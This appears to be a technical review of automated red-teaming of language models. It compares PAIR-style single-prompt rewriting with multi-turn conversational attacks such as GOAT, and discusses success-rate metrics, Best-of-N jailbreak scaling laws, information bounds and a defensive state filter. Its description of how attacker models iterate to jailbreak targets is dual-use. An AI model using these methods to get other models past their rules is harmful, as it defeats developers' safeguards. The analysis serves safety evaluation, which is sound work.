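# Rewriting single prompts versus adapting within a conversation in automated red-teaming of language models

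## Two ways an attacker can use a model's replies

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to search for inputs that make another language model break its developer's rules, such as a ban on insulting people or giving out private data. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The purpose is to measure and repair weaknesses before the model reaches the public.

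An attacker model writes test messages, the target model (the one under test) replies, and a judge, usually another language model or a smaller classifier, decides whether each reply breaks the rules. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of this arrangement. One model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Perez and colleagues automated the work because hiring people to write tests is expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. Half a million machine-written questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the attacker was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but the attacker had settled on one weak spot, and 78% of its questions contained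 the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues also warned that classifiers miss some offensive replies and flag some harmless ones, so a person or a second classifier may have to check what the first one flags.

The case for automation has changed little since. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced an attacker model that the company keeps for internal use, again argued that human testing takes too long to design and run. It added that people cannot produce enough successful attacks to train the next model to resist them. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. According to *EvoFlint* (2026), automated red-teaming is now the main way safety teams stress-test large models before release.

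The behaviour being searched for doesn't have to be harmful. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats red-teaming as a special case of finding inputs that bring out any behaviour a tester can specify and check. In one of its tests, the goal is to get a model to say "I made a mistake" after it has given a correct answer.

### Who keeps the history

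Even when a reply doesn't break the rules, such as a refusal or a partial answer, the attacker can use it to write a better message. The two methods differ in whether the attacker sends that message in a new conversation or as the next turn in the same one.

In fresh-prompt search, the attacker revises its prompt and sends the new version to the target in a new conversation, so only the attacker keeps the history. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) proposes PAIR, a method that works this way ("jailbreaking" means getting a model past its rules). With in-conversation adaptation, the attacker writes the next message in the same conversation, so the target also has the earlier messages and replies in its context. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman et al., 2024) describes GOAT, a system that uses this approach.

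According to *EvoFlint*, the first wave of automated methods looked for one good prompt. Attacks over several turns can still get less attention. OpenAI's technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026) lists them among the areas in which the company's attacker has had less training so far.

"Memory" here means that the transcript of the conversation is part of the target's input. A chat model does not store the conversation between messages, so the software around it supplies the transcript again each time. If the tester leaves the transcript out, the target has no memory of the conversation.

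This makes the notation short. Let $M$ be the target model, $q$ a message and $r$ the reply. In fresh-prompt search every reply is

$$r = M(q).$$

In a conversation, the reply at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, that is, all the pairs $(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. The second formula follows Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that run over several turns. $H_0$ is empty, so the first message of any conversation is a fresh prompt and the two approaches can only part ways at the second query. $M$ is also not a function in the strict sense. Most models choose their words partly at random, and the same $q$ can bring back a different $r$.

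In both approaches, the attacker can work from the same information, namely the forbidden request, its own earlier messages, the target's replies, and often the judge's scores. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by what the attacker works from, how the number of turns is set, and which history the target gets. It rightly treats the editing of that history separately from the attacker's use of replies, because some methods fall between the two approaches. Methods that use backtracking, for example, delete a refused message from the target's history but keep it in the attacker's. Deleting every earlier turn from the target's history, refused or not, would turn such a method into fresh-prompt search.

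### Three queries about the colour blue

Suppose a developer tells a model never to use the word "blue", and a tester wants to know how reliably the model obeys. The judge is a line of code that checks the latest reply for the word and returns 1 or 0. Judging is harder in real tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for the word "hibiscus" as an example of a criterion that is perfectly precise but irrelevant to safety. The exchanges below are invented.

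In fresh-prompt search, the attacker sends each message in a new, empty conversation. Its first message asks what colour a clear sky is at noon. The target replies that it cannot name that colour, and the judge returns 0. The attacker uses the question, the refusal and the score to write a less direct message, which asks for the colours of the rainbow in order. Because the conversation is new, the target's input contains nothing about the sky. The target lists six colours and leaves one out. The judge returns 0 again, but this result is more encouraging because the target did most of the task. The attacker uses both failures to write a third message, which asks for a description of the French flag. The reply begins with "blue", and the judge returns 1. The tester now has a single message that worked without any preceding conversation and can be sent unchanged to another model.

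In-conversation adaptation can open with the same question and get the same refusal. The second message then asks for three things that have the colour the target just refused to name. The target can interpret this request because it has the transcript, and it lists the sea, sapphires and the flag of Greece. The judge returns 0. The third message asks for a sentence about the last item on the list, the target describes a blue and white flag, and the judge returns 1. This time the tester has a transcript of three messages, and the last is of little use without the first two.

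The inputs at each step were these. The developer's instruction about the word "blue" is in the target's input throughout.

| Query | Attacker's input | Target's input in fresh-prompt search | Target's input in in-conversation adaptation | Judge's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $r_1$ |
| 2 | the goal, $q_1$, $r_1$, first score | $q_2$ | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$ | $r_2$ |
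| 3 | the goal, $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, both scores | $q_3$ | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, $q_3$ | $r_3$ |

Memory can also hurt the attacker. The refusal at the first query stays in the target's input for the rest of the conversation and may make further refusals more likely. Backtracking is meant to prevent this by removing the refusal from the conversation. Fresh-prompt search doesn't have this problem because each query starts a new conversation.

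### Feedback and memory vary separately

Both versions of the blue example use feedback, in the sense that each message depends on earlier replies. A tester can do without it. Crossing feedback with memory gives four procedures:

| | Target does not remember earlier messages | Target remembers earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker does not use replies** | Resampling | Planned conversation |
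| **Attacker uses replies** | Fresh-prompt search | In-conversation adaptation |

Resampling means making repeated independent attempts. The tester asks the target the question about the sky in three separate, empty conversations and relies on the randomness of the replies. In a planned conversation, the tester writes all three messages beforehand and sends them in order regardless of the replies. Stopping at the first success does not count as feedback here because it doesn't change any message. In some of the methods that Feng and colleagues describe, the judge is used only to stop at the first success, while in others the attacker receives the judge's score or reasons.

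The literature has no settled names for these cells. Feng and colleagues call an attacker "static" if it writes everything in advance and "interactive" if it reads the replies. Zhang and colleagues call these "offline" and "online". Huang and colleagues use "offline" for an attacker that writes each turn from the replies to earlier turns, which is what Zhang and colleagues call "online". They use "online" for a method that trains the attacker on the target's responses to the attacker's own messages.

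Why bother with four cells, when the interest is mostly in two? Because an experiment that compares cells on a diagonal changes two things at once. Call the success rates of the four procedures $R$ (resampling), $F$ (fresh-prompt search), $P$ (planned conversation) and $A$ (in-conversation adaptation). Then

$$A - R = (F - R) + (P - R) + (A - F - P + R).$$

The first bracket is the gain from feedback alone, the second is the gain from memory alone, and the third is what the two add in combination. Suppose $R$ is 20% and $A$ is 60%, a gap of 40 points. If $F$ is 35% and $P$ is 40%, then 15 points come from feedback, 20 from memory and 5 from the combination. If $F$ is 55% and $P$ is 22%, then 35 come from feedback, 2 from memory and 3 from the combination. An experimenter who measured only $R$ and $A$ would see the same result in both cases, and in the second could credit the conversation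 with a gain that came almost entirely from reading the replies.

The comparison along the other diagonal may be even harder to interpret. $F - P$ equals the gain from feedback minus the gain from memory, so a difference of zero could mean that neither helps or that both produce equally large gains.

Comparisons along a row or down a column avoid this. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), on conversations about mental health, describes a simulated user that either follows a preset path of rising pressure, ignoring the replies, or chooses each step based on the previous reply. The target can draw on the earlier conversation in both modes, so comparing them isolates the effect of adapting to replies. Comparing fresh-prompt search with in-conversation adaptation can, in principle, isolate the effect of the target's memory. In practice, the attacker model, the judge and the amount of searching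 must all match, and the amount of searching is hard to match because it is measured in different units for the two approaches.

### Queries, turns, attempts and success rates

A query is one message sent to the target model, whether or not it starts a new conversation. A turn is one message and its reply within a conversation. The two counts can differ because a message deleted by backtracking still counts as a query but no longer appears as a turn. A behaviour is one forbidden request in a test set. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the experimenter allows for one behaviour, and a run that succeeds early can use far fewer.

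An attempt is one complete try at eliciting a behaviour. Depending on the method, it can be a single prompt, a series of revisions or a whole conversation.

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of behaviours for which the judge records a success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, researchers use it to report the share of goals they reach rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A behaviour elicited on the fiftieth attempt counts as much as one elicited on the first. ASR@k makes the number of attempts explicit by giving the share of behaviours with at least one success in $k$ attempts, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. In GOAT, for instance, an attempt is a conversation of up to five turns, so its ASR@10 allows up to 50 queries for each behaviour.

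Papers also differ in when they count a conversation as a successful attack. For their main results, Feng and colleagues judge only the last reply, whereas Pavlova and colleagues count a success if any reply was unsafe. If the target gives an unsafe reply at the third turn but a safe one at the end, the attack succeeds only under the second rule.

Developers' reports mix units in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives separate results for single prompts and for conversations. In the conversations, another Claude model plays the user, following a specification that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. The single-prompt result is the share of replies that were harmless, while the conversation result is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A longer conversation offers more chances to fail, so a lower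 figure for conversations would not by itself show that memory is the cause.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the assumed threat. Changing any of these four can change the rate for the same model. A high rate is also not informative in itself. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both models of acceptable risk and dangerous ones, its result doesn't help the developer tell which kind they have.

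How much the choice of unit can matter is easiest to see with a fixed budget. Sixty queries buy 60 resamples, or 20 series of three revisions, or 12 conversations of five turns. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a single resample succeeds 2% of the time, the probability that at least one of 60 resamples will succeed is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. The last column below gives the success rate each kind of attempt needs to do equally well.

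| Procedure | What 60 queries buy | Measure | Success rate per attempt needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 60 single prompts | ASR@60 | 2.0% |
| Fresh-prompt search | 20 series of three revisions | ASR@20 | 5.9% |
| In-conversation adaptation | 12 conversations of five turns | ASR@12 | 9.6% |

If a single prompt succeeds 2% of the time and a five-turn conversation succeeds 8% of the time, an attacker with a budget of sixty messages does better by sending the prompt sixty times than by holding twelve conversations. A paper that compared one conversation with one prompt would conclude the opposite.

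Mismatches of this kind occur in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method sampled 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second sampled a single reply. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the unmodified requests from a large study of jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. Fifty resamples at a high-randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% of the best jailbreak in that study. This similarity is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different judges and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. It is still reason enough to use resampling as the baseline that any method with several tries ought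 to beat.

When success rates differ between behaviours, the average success rate for single prompts is not enough to predict ASR@60 with the formula. Suppose prompts never succeed on half of the behaviours and succeed 4% of the time on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 60 resamples now succeed on only about 46% of behaviours instead of 70%, because resampling never works on the first half.

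A query budget also leaves out some of the resources an attack uses. Over a five-turn conversation, the target's input grows from one message to nine messages and replies, so the target processes 25 in all, compared with five for five fresh prompts. A budget that counts only queries at test time also leaves out those used in training. Huang and colleagues use a few thousand queries to train an attacker to elicit one type of behaviour, though the trained attacker can then write many test cases, and with enough of them the number of training queries per test case is small. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the numbers of turns, retries, interactions with the target and sampled strategies before they compare methods, and they find that these limits and the choice of judge change which method performs best.

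## What theory says about the value of feedback

Reading the target's replies is useful only if it leads to a higher success rate than making the same number of queries without reading them. Without feedback, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that each attempt succeeds.

### The break-even rate for a conversation

Take a single prompt that succeeds 5% of the time. Five independent tries succeed at least once with probability

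$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%.$$

Five independent tries of a prompt that succeeds 5% of the time have a 22.6% chance of at least one success. A five-turn conversation also uses five queries, so it is the better use of them only if it succeeds more than 22.6% of the time. The threshold rises to 40.1% for a ten-turn conversation. It also rises with the strength of the prompt, so if the prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a five-turn conversation must succeed more than 67.2% of the time.

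These thresholds compare query budgets, and the average number of queries used can differ. A resampler that stops at its first success uses about 4.5 of its five queries on average, and a conversation that succeeds at the third turn uses three.

The threshold depends on the budget when some behaviours are harder than others, but not when all are equally hard. For example, the prompt might succeed 10% of the time on half of the behaviours and never on the rest, which still averages 5%, while the conversation succeeds 15% of the time on all of them.

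| Query budget per behaviour | Resampling the prompt | Repeating the five-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 96.1% |

The prompt does better with a small budget and much worse with a large one. The ranking of real methods can also reverse as the budget grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that succeeded less often on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

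### Why repeated sampling levels off

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows with the number of attempts. They sent each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, up to 10,000 times, with random changes to its characters that did not depend on earlier replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when they were sent once, unaltered. It complied with 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000, so the last hundredfold increase in attempts less than doubled the success rate.

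Across many models the curve followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. When success is already common, the left side is close to the share of behaviours still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

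This is odd, because the formula for independent attempts predicts a much faster, exponential fall in failures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy. Using the data of Hughes and colleagues, they found that failures on each single request do fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because a few requests have such tiny success probabilities that they survive thousands of attempts and come to dominate what is left. They also proved the link. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, then for large $k$

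$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in the average implies a tail of this kind. Llama 3 8B is the exception that fits the explanation. Hughes and colleagues eventually broke it on every request, so it had no tail of very hard ones, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

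Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that success probabilities across behaviours follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means many behaviours with success probabilities near zero. For large $N$,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

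With 100 attempts per behaviour, the paper's best estimator predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The parameters are specific to one combination of attacker, target, judge and test set, so changing any of these can change the forecast.

One of their simulations uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives an average success probability of 9.1% per attempt. The table compares that case with one in which every behaviour has exactly this probability.

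| Attempts | All behaviours equally hard | Beta distribution with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 95.8% |

Given the figures in the right-hand column, feedback is most valuable on the behaviours that repeated attempts rarely break, and an average over easy and hard behaviours can hide that. Suppose reading replies doubled the success probability of every attempt on every behaviour. For small probabilities, that is about the same as doubling the number of attempts, so the share of behaviours still unbroken after 1,000 attempts would fall from 10.6% to about 8.1%. If feedback instead guaranteed at least a 1% chance of success per attempt on even the hardest behaviour, that share would be below 0.01%.

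The success rate of an adaptive method's later attempts can also be misleading, because the easy behaviours have dropped out by then. Under the same Beta distribution, behaviours that have survived ten resamples have an average success probability of 2.8% on the next one, and those that have survived a hundred have 0.4%, even though the attack itself has not become worse. An adaptive method whose success rate per query stays level is therefore doing better than resampling.

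Researchers disagree about how far the power law extends. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) adds an exponential factor, so that the unbroken share falls as $k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$. The constant $\mu$ is above zero when even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of an unsafe reply. Halder and colleagues saw this faster fall when they added optimised text to prompts for a small Llama model, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. In Biroli's model, presented in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the exponent instead drifts slowly as attempts increase, and the apparent switch to exponential decay may simply reflect the limited number of requests in a test set. Biroli fitted five parameters per model on at most 100 variations of each request and could extrapolate to 10,000, though only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.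 The theory assumes that the attacker draws every variation independently, so it does not describe PAIR and other methods that use the model's replies to revise a prompt.

All of these formulas also require attempts that differ. If a target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sixty repeats amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies for each behaviour by the number of attempts. Its main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Variation in the prompt matters too. With 500 text attempts on three leading models, Hughes and colleagues did between 3.5 and 22 times as well with altered prompts as with exact repeats. If PAIR does better than exact repeats, the gain could therefore come from the variety of its prompts rather than from feedback.

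### What a reply can tell the attacker

A guessing game shows the separate benefits of variety and feedback. A player trying to find a whole number from 1 to 16 needs 16 tries on average if they guess at random and may repeat guesses. Working through a shuffled list without repeats takes 8.5 on average, and the player can write that list in advance. If the answers are only "right" and "wrong", no strategy beats the list, because a wrong guess rules out one number and gives no hint about the others. If the answers are "higher" and "lower", halving the range each time takes 3.4 guesses on average. Feedback therefore helps only to the extent that a failed try gives information about the tries that remain.

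Even a bare record of successes and failures can help an attacker who chooses repeatedly from the same set of jailbreak methods. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests bandit algorithms, which shift their choices towards methods that have worked so far. When only the ten weakest methods were available, three of these algorithms averaged about 50% success across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing uniformly at random.

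Information theory measures such hints in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits that seeing one reveals about the other. Suppose that half of an attacker's phrasings never work and the other half work 30% of the time, which is about how often the successful text prompts of Hughes and colleagues worked when sent again. One success-or-failure result then carries, on average, 0.17 bits about which kind of phrasing it is. A single refusal lowers the chance that a phrasing is one that can work from 50% to only 41%, so an attacker that drops a prompt after one refusal will often drop one that could have worked.

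Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this measure to bound the number of queries an attack needs:

$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}, \qquad I_{\max} = \sup_x I(Z;T \mid X=x).$$

Here $T$ is the target property that the attacker wants to learn, such as the text of a hidden instruction. $X$ is the message the attacker sends, and $Z$ is everything the attacker sees in return, which can include the model's visible reasoning or the probabilities it gave to each word. $I(Z;T \mid X=x)$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $T$ when the message is $x$, and $I_{\max}$ is its largest value over all possible messages. $N_{\min}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of queries that reduces the probability of failure to $\varepsilon$, the level the attacker tolerates.

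With $\varepsilon = 1/16$, the numerator is $\log_2 16 = 4$. The attacker therefore needs at least 4 queries if each reveals at most one bit, and at least 40 if each reveals at most a tenth of a bit.

The guessing game with 16 equally likely numbers fits these figures, since finding the number with certainty takes exactly four bits. An attacker who accepts one error in sixteen needs only about 3.4 bits, so at a tenth of a bit per query the true minimum is closer to 35 queries. The bound fails for some $T$, although Kaneko and Baldwin state it for every $T$. If $T$ is a yes-or-no fact and the reply reveals it outright, one query is enough, but the formula still gives a minimum of four. Their more careful version for $K$ possible values leads to the simple formula only when $K$ is large enough, which means at least 41 for $\varepsilon = 1/16$.

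The proof also assumes that $T$ stays fixed throughout the attack and that each of the target's replies depends only on the current message, on $T$, and on randomness that is independent of $T$ and of all earlier messages and replies. Kaneko and Baldwin also prove that an adaptive attacker can roughly match the bound, but that proof assumes a yes-or-no $T$ with equal odds and independent observations that each carry the same information.

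The bound shows less about the value of feedback itself than it seems to, because it applies to attackers who ignore replies as well as to those who use them. In the guessing game, a player who may ask any yes-or-no question can write four questions in advance, one for each binary digit of the number, and learn as much as a player who chooses each question after the previous answer. Only the final step, naming the number, has to depend on the answers.

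The framework fits jailbreaking less well than it fits stealing a hidden text. Kaneko and Baldwin let $T$ be the flag that marks a reply as harmful or not, but an attacker can see that from the reply. The hard part is getting a harmful reply, and knowing for certain that a target will refuse does not make it comply. The bound makes more sense here if $T$ is something the attacker can act on, such as which of many phrasings the target fails to refuse.

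### Tests of the bound on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the prediction on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to recover hidden system prompts, jailbreak the models, or recover articles the models had been trained to forget. The non-adaptive attacker paraphrased a starting request until it succeeded or reached a cap of 2,000 queries. The adaptive attackers were PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose changes to the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin varied how much the attacker could see and estimated the bits per query with trained neural networks.

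If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the bits per query, a log-log plot of one against the other has a slope of −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attackers | Slope, non-adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
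| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Adaptive attackers needed about half as many queries when each query gave them twice as much information. With only the answer visible, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding word probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that showing both cuts queries roughly tenfold, so the exact factor is uncertain. Making the target's output less random reduced the bits per query and increased the number of queries an attack needed, with the slope still near −1.

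The contrast between the two columns is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. The paraphrasing attacker never used the word probabilities, so showing them could not lower its query count, and the design nearly guaranteed a flat slope. It needed far more queries than PAIR and GCG, but those methods also write their prompts differently. A fair test of feedback would run the same attacker with and without access to the replies. The adaptive results are more useful because they suggest that an attacker who revises prompts gains more from a detailed reply and little from a bare refusal.

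### When a message also changes the target

None of these tests involved a conversation, and the bound's assumptions fit fresh-prompt search but rule out conversations. In a conversation, each message draws a reply that may inform the attacker, and it also changes the context in which the target reads the next message.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has a standard way to write this down. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply it to dialogue:

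$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k = g(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

Here $u_k$ is the user's message at turn $k$ and $z_k$ is the reply, both written as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The state $x_k$ summarises the conversation so far. The function $f$ describes how a message changes the state, and $g$ describes the reply that results. The attacker sees $z_k$ but not $x_k$, so it must infer the state from the replies. In fresh-prompt search the state resets to zero before every message, so the reply is always $g(f(0,u_k),u_k)$.

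An open-loop attacker fixes $u_1, \ldots, u_K$ before the conversation starts. That is a planned conversation. A closed-loop attacker chooses each message by a rule $\pi$ that takes in the record so far,

$$u_k = \pi(u_1, z_1, \ldots, u_{k-1}, z_{k-1}),$$

which is in-conversation adaptation. If the attacker knew $f$ and $g$ exactly and the target had no randomness, it could work out every reply beforehand, and closing the loop would gain nothing. Feedback is valuable in a conversation because the attacker is uncertain about the target, either because the target's replies vary or because the attacker doesn't know how it will react.

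Suppose an attacker wants a target model to say "blue" against its instructions, and the target will name the colour only while continuing a description it has already begun. The attacker's first message asks the target to begin describing a flag, and the target picks the French or the Finnish flag with equal probability. The second message has to ask about the stripes or the cross, whichever matches. A conversation planned in advance has to guess, so it succeeds half the time. An attacker that reads the first reply always succeeds. Single prompts, each sent in a new conversation, never succeed, even with feedback. Compared with single prompts without feedback, feedback alone therefore adds nothing, memory alone adds 50 percentage points, and the two together add 100. If the target always picked the French flag, the planned conversation would also always succeed, and feedback would add nothing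 to it.

That last case also shows where the information bound fails. The first reply is entirely predictable and carries zero bits, so the formula predicts that infinitely many queries are needed. But the conversation succeeds in two queries because the first message changes the state.

Open-loop attacks work on real models. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to write a whole conversation without seeing any replies, partly to save queries in training, and reports better results than single-prompt methods and than conversations built from hand-made designs or templates. As it points out, a single prompt is a conversation of one turn. With unlimited queries, then, the best conversation can't be worse than the best prompt, but with a fixed query budget the break-even rate applies again. There is still some reason to expect replies to be useful. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues,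 2026) found that only a few turns drive a conversation's success. It also found that a turn's contribution depends on the conversation so far and on the target model, both of which a planner has to guess at if it can't see the replies.

However, memory makes it harder to learn how wording affects the target's replies. Fresh prompts all start from the same state, so an attacker can compare the replies to two phrasings directly. In a conversation, the target has already seen the first phrasing when it receives the second, so a different reply could come from the new wording or from the changed state. To tell these apart, the attacker would have to replay the conversation up to the same point, which takes more queries.

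Some outputs may be unreachable whatever messages the attacker sends. *GenCtrl* (2026) defines the reachable set as all the outputs that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state within a given number of steps. In its tests, current models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, meaning that a user often can't get every output they might want from every starting point. Feedback can speed up the search for a sequence that works, but it can't add outputs to the reachable set.

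For the defender, the state matters because a harmless reply can leave the conversation one message away from a failure. A judge that scores only the latest reply would miss this. Hu and colleagues call a model invariantly safe if it has a set of safe replies that no reasonable next message can lead it out of. They trained a small network to predict failures from the state and the next message, and blocked the messages it flagged. The training conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the filter also worked on other models. Against GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of one conversational attack from 60% to 3.5% and of another from 56.5% to 26%. This suggests that the estimated state helps predict where a conversation is heading, though some of the effect may come from blocking harmless messages as well. On Llama 3 8B, the filter's stricter setting lowered the score on a standard test of general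 knowledge from 66% to 47%.

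## Tests of methods that rewrite a single prompt

The standard example of fresh-prompt search is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Chao and colleagues introduced it in October 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline in late 2026.

### How PAIR works

A single series of PAIR goes through these steps:

1. The attacker model reads the forbidden request and writes a prompt.
2. The target receives that prompt in an empty conversation and replies.
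3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. A 1 ends the search.
4. After a 0, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's own conversation. The attacker writes a few sentences on what to improve and then a revised prompt, which goes to the target as in step 2.

A score of 1 ends the search, so the attacker receives only scores of 0. Anything else it learns must come from the wording of the reply.

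Chao and colleagues run $N$ series in parallel, each with at most $K$ prompts, for a maximum of $N \times K$ queries. Their standard setting is 30 series of 3 prompts, or 90 queries. The attacker sees only the earlier failures in the series it is working on, so a run that uses all 90 queries sends 30 prompts without feedback, 30 after one failure and 30 after two.

### What PAIR achieved in 2023 and 2024

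The main experiment used the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench, a public test set. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, run with enough randomness for the 30 series to differ. The targets ran with randomness set to zero, so sending the same prompt twice had little point. The results come from the July 2024 revision of the paper and cover models now several generations old. The last column is calculated from the other two.

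| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success if each failure costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The reported average number of queries covers only the behaviours on which PAIR succeeded. On GPT-4, 48 successes at 23.7 queries each come to about 1,140 queries, but the 52 failures each used the full query budget and add another 4,680. The omission matters most for the models on which PAIR succeeded least often. Claude Instant appears to take fewer queries to break than GPT-4, at 13.7, because its average covers three easy behaviours and leaves out 97 failures.

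The judge also affects these rates. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because it raised few false alarms. On 100 examples labeled by the majority vote of three human annotators, it flagged 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real successes. The true rates may therefore be higher, and some searches probably continued after they had already succeeded.

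Some prompts work on more than one model, so testers don't always have to find new prompts for each model. Of the prompts that worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna and 44% on Gemini Pro, but none worked on Claude 2.1.

### First guesses and revisions

To see how much revision contributed, Chao and colleagues let PAIR run for up to 12 prompts in a series and recorded which prompt succeeded. Successes came most often on the first or second prompt, and later prompts brought diminishing returns. PAIR did worse in series of more than 50 prompts because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

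An attack that succeeds on its first prompt has not used feedback. If the 30 series advance in step, the first 30 queries for each behaviour are all first prompts. An average of 10.0 queries per success on Vicuna would then mean that at least 70% of the successes came before the attacker had read any reply.

The diminishing returns are weaker evidence against feedback than they look, because the behaviours that remain for later prompts are mostly hard ones. Revised prompts could work several times better than first prompts on the same behaviours and still succeed less often overall.

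Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions, with Vicuna as the target. The success rate fell from 93% to 87% when the attacker no longer wrote an assessment of what to improve. With 100 behaviours, a six-point gap could easily be chance, and what appears to be the same standard setup scored 88% in the main experiment. The attacker still saw the target's replies in both versions, so the test measures the value of writing out some reasoning about a reply, not the value of the reply itself.

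The choice of attacker model and its initial instructions seem to have mattered more. Removing the worked examples from the instructions cut the success rate from 93% to 76%. Replacing Mixtral with GPT-3.5 as the attacker cut it from 88% to 69%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's safety training and partly to formatting errors.

A run of 90 first prompts with no revision would settle the question, but Chao and colleagues did not report one.

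### Repeating the first attempt

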